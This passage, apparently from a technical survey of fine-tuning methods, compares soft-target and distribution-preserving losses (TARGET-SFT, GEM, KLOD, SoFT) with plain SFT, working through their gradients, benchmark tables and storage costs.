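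Unlike SoFT's target, TARGET-SFT's target contains the model's current probabilities and changes with them. The push on the example's token is $(1 - p_y)\,r_y$, which is positive until the token has all the probability. So TARGET-SFT at a single position still ends at the one-hot target if training goes on long enough, but the teacher changes how fast it gets there. DFT's push is $(1 - p_y)\,p_y$, and TARGET-SFT replaces the last factor with $r_y$, an average of the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token. The push is substantial when only the student gives the token a low probability, and small when both do.

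Xie and colleagues tested ten pairings of a model with a dataset, and TARGET-SFT had the best average in all ten. The teacher was usually the instruction-tuned version of the model in training. Five of the pairings show the range:

| Model and training data | Base | SFT | DFT | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 14.9% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 30.8% | 38.1% |
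| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 15.8% | 23.9% | 37.3% | 25.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 15.8% | 40.6% | 32.2% | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.6% | 47.4% | 38.6% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.5% | 40.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% | 52.7% |

Distillation here means training on a mixture of the teacher's distribution and the one-hot target. It is the fairest comparison, since plain SFT and DFT don't use the teacher. The OpenR1 row makes the two methods that use a teacher look better than they should, because Xie and colleagues sampled those two models' answers at a lower temperature and excluded the least likely tokens, but sampled the other models' answers without these adjustments.

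In the two rows where plain SFT beats DFT, the unlikely tokens probably contained much of what the model had to learn, because the OpenR1 answers come from DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model started with little medical skill. DFT gives those tokens little weight. TARGET-SFT does the same unless the teacher supports them, and it beat plain SFT in both rows, though by only 0.3 points in the second.

Weighting the teacher by $1 - p_y$ accounts for a small part of the gain. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on OpenR1, this adaptive weight scored 41.2%, compared with 39.1% for a constant weight of 0.5. Constant weights of 0.2 and 1.0 did much worse, at 28.5% and 31.8%, so the adaptive weight mostly spares the developer from searching for the right constant. The benchmarks cover only the subject each model trained on, so they don't measure changes in its other skills.

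### Pushing down only the leading competitor

GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) needs neither a teacher nor a copy of the base model. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that the SFT gradient takes probability from every non-target token, including sensible ones such as "tea" where the example has "coffee", and never stops doing so.

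Their simplest remedy pushes down only the model's most likely token, and stops once the example's token is the most likely. For training, they use a smoother version that replaces each $p_v$ in the SFT gradient with a sharpened probability $s_v$, computed by dividing the logits by $\beta < 1$ before the softmax. For $\beta = 0.5$, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

| Token | Probability | SFT gradient | GEM gradient, $\beta = 0.5$ |
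|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | +0.935 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.043 |
| C (target) | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.981 |
| D | 0.04 | +0.04 | +0.003 |
| E | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.0002 |

Nearly all of the downward push falls on A, and the ratios between B, D and E barely change. GEM's push also nearly disappears once the target is likely. When the target has probability 0.90 and a single competitor has the remaining 0.10, the SFT push is still 0.10, but the GEM push is about 0.01.

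This case is awkward in Xie and colleagues' framework because A's implied target is 0.70 − 0.935, or −0.235. They allow negative targets for tokens the loss steers the model away from. Klypa and Cherednichenko offer a more natural interpretation, proving that GEM's gradient is $\beta$ times that of ordinary cross-entropy applied to the sharpened distribution. GEM therefore trains the sharpened distribution to fit the data, which leaves the unsharpened one flatter than the data. If A follows a repeated context 60% of the time and C 40%, training with $\beta = 0.5$ brings their unsharpened probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45.

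Training normally and then flattening the distribution when sampling therefore gives part of GEM's extra variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two approaches aren't equivalent in practice, because SFT stops long before either loss reaches its optimum and the paths to those optima differ. For a context with only one continuation, both optima are the one-hot target.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that GEM did about as well as ordinary SFT on the tasks themselves, but better with repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B's answers were chosen from many samples, they scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in code generation after GEM than after SFT. GEM often needed only half as many samples to match the alternatives. It also reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%.

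### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing is a hard test of this because the developer wants to change one answer and nothing else. *KLOD*, by Jeong and colleagues, divides this task among three terms.

One term raises the target token's log-odds, $\log\frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}$, and stops applying once $p_y$ reaches a threshold, normally 0.85. Its logit gradient is the SFT gradient divided by $1 - p_y$, so it doesn't shrink as $p_y$ approaches the threshold. Another term removes the target token from the distribution, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and penalises the KL divergence from the base model's distribution after the same steps. In the five-token example, that means keeping A, B, D and E at 0.778, 0.167, 0.044 and 0.011 of the probability not assigned to C. The last term penalises any change in the predictions at the prompt's positions.

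An ordinary KL penalty works against the edit, pushing the probability of C back towards 0.10 while the loss pushes it towards 0.85. KLOD avoids this conflict by leaving C, the target, out of the penalty in its second term.

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct by training one matrix in one layer on counterfactual statements from the CounterFact dataset. The table shows how often the model gave the edited answer, how often it still did so when the prompt was rephrased, how often its predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same, and its average score on five general benchmarks.

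| Version | Edited prompt | Rephrased | Unrelated, unchanged | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
| Ordinary SFT loss | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |
| KLOD without the prompt term | 99.6% | 52.1% | 41.3% | 60.7 |
| The same, with an ordinary KL penalty | 99.7% | 53.7% | 32.9% | 57.7 |
| KLOD without the non-target term | 99.7% | 52.7% | 9.2% | 60.8 |
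| KLOD without either | 99.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 44.2 |

This is the best evidence so far that the non-target distribution matters in itself. All the versions make the edit, but removing the non-target term lowers the score on unrelated prompts by 36 points. Stopping at 0.85 helps very little on its own. The non-target distribution also drifted far less with KLOD. At the edited answers, the KL divergence among non-target tokens was 0.15 after KLOD and 9.0 after the ordinary loss.

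The term also helped most for the facts to which the base model gave the lowest probability, adding 46 points for the least likely quarter and 33 for the most likely quarter. This is consistent with the gradient, which pushes the model's previous predictions down more when the target is surprising. In ZsRE, a set of factual questions where the new answers were less surprising, the ordinary loss already left 51% of unrelated predictions unchanged, and KLOD raised this to 86%. The prompt term was about as useful as the non-target term on ZsRE.

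KLOD still changed more than half of the unrelated CounterFact predictions, and its edits carried over to rephrased prompts less often than those made with the ordinary loss. Raising the threshold to almost 1 increased the share of rephrased prompts that reflected the edit to 62.4%, but reduced the share of unrelated predictions left unchanged to 19.5%. Some of this tradeoff looks unavoidable, because an edit reaches rephrased and unrelated prompts through the same shared weights. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, KLOD beat the ordinary loss on both measures.

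### When holding on to the base prevents learning

Fu and colleagues report a case where the plain KL penalty failed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, with and without a KL penalty of weight 0.2 towards the base model.

| Model | Five maths benchmarks | Three benchmarks outside maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 38.2% | 28.6% |

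The penalty lowered scores by 16 points in maths and 21 points outside it, so it didn't even protect general ability. The base model scored only 15% on multiple-choice science and general knowledge, mostly because it hadn't learned to answer in the expected way, and keeping the fine-tuned model close to it preserved that weakness.

A weight of 0.2 may be enough to do this because the answers are long and small reductions in probability compound, though this is a guess at the mechanism. The target still gives every example token a probability of at least 0.83, if the penalty has the form in the first table (Fu and colleagues don't give the order of the two distributions). Suppose a solution has 20 points where DeepSeek-R1 would go on reasoning and the base model would do something else, such as stopping. At 0.83 each, the chance of following DeepSeek-R1 at all 20 is under 3%. Fu and colleagues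 sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and would raise the chance to about 27%.

This result is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, a model that had SFT with the penalty *after* reinforcement learning scores 38.3%, with almost identical results on the individual benchmarks. The two rows may describe the same model. If so, the proper comparison is with SFT after reinforcement learning without the penalty, which scored 37.4%, so the penalty did no harm. The penalty would also have pulled the model back toward its state before reinforcement learning, which is an odd state to preserve.

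The one benchmark where SoFT clearly did worse than plain SFT provides firmer evidence. It consists of tasks in a computer terminal, and Qwen3-8B solved 7.3% of them before training, 16.0% after plain SFT and 9.3% after SoFT. In the terminal data, the base model already gave 87% of the example tokens a probability above 0.9, and SoFT put a positive weight on 9.3% of them. What plain SFT learned there required larger changes than SoFT's budget allowed.

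The usefulness of the base distribution depends on what the base model gets right. For Qwen2.5-7B in medicine, plain SFT lowered the score from 48.5% to 40.4%, and a softer target was clearly better. When the goal is a format, tool or reasoning style that the base model would almost never produce, the ratios among its preferred tokens are of little use, and half the probability at each step is too much to leave on those tokens. The sampling method also matters. If the model always picks its most likely token, the new token only needs to rank first, which a probability floor just above 0.5 guarantees. In KLOD's tests, which score the most likely token, most edits succeeded once the threshold passed 0.5.

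### What the extra distribution costs

Plain SFT needs only one token ID per position. A soft target needs a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which can be computed by a second model during training or loaded from storage. The SoFT reasoning data contain at most 144 million positions, so storing every distribution would take up to about 29 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per probability.

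Jing and colleagues store only the base model's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens and the example's token, plus a single total for everything else, which would reduce the same data to around 30 gigabytes. Xie and colleagues keep the teacher's top 64 tokens. Because SoFT keeps only a total for the tail, it protects the ratios among the leading alternatives but not those among the remaining tokens. KLOD compares whole distributions and takes 0.37 seconds per CounterFact edit on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.16 seconds for the ordinary loss.

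TARGET-SFT also restricts the choice of teacher. It multiplies the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so the two models must share a vocabulary and the developer must have access to the teacher's probabilities. This rules out most closed models, whose users see only text. Developers can still use SoFT to train on those models' answers, because it needs only the probabilities of the model it starts from.
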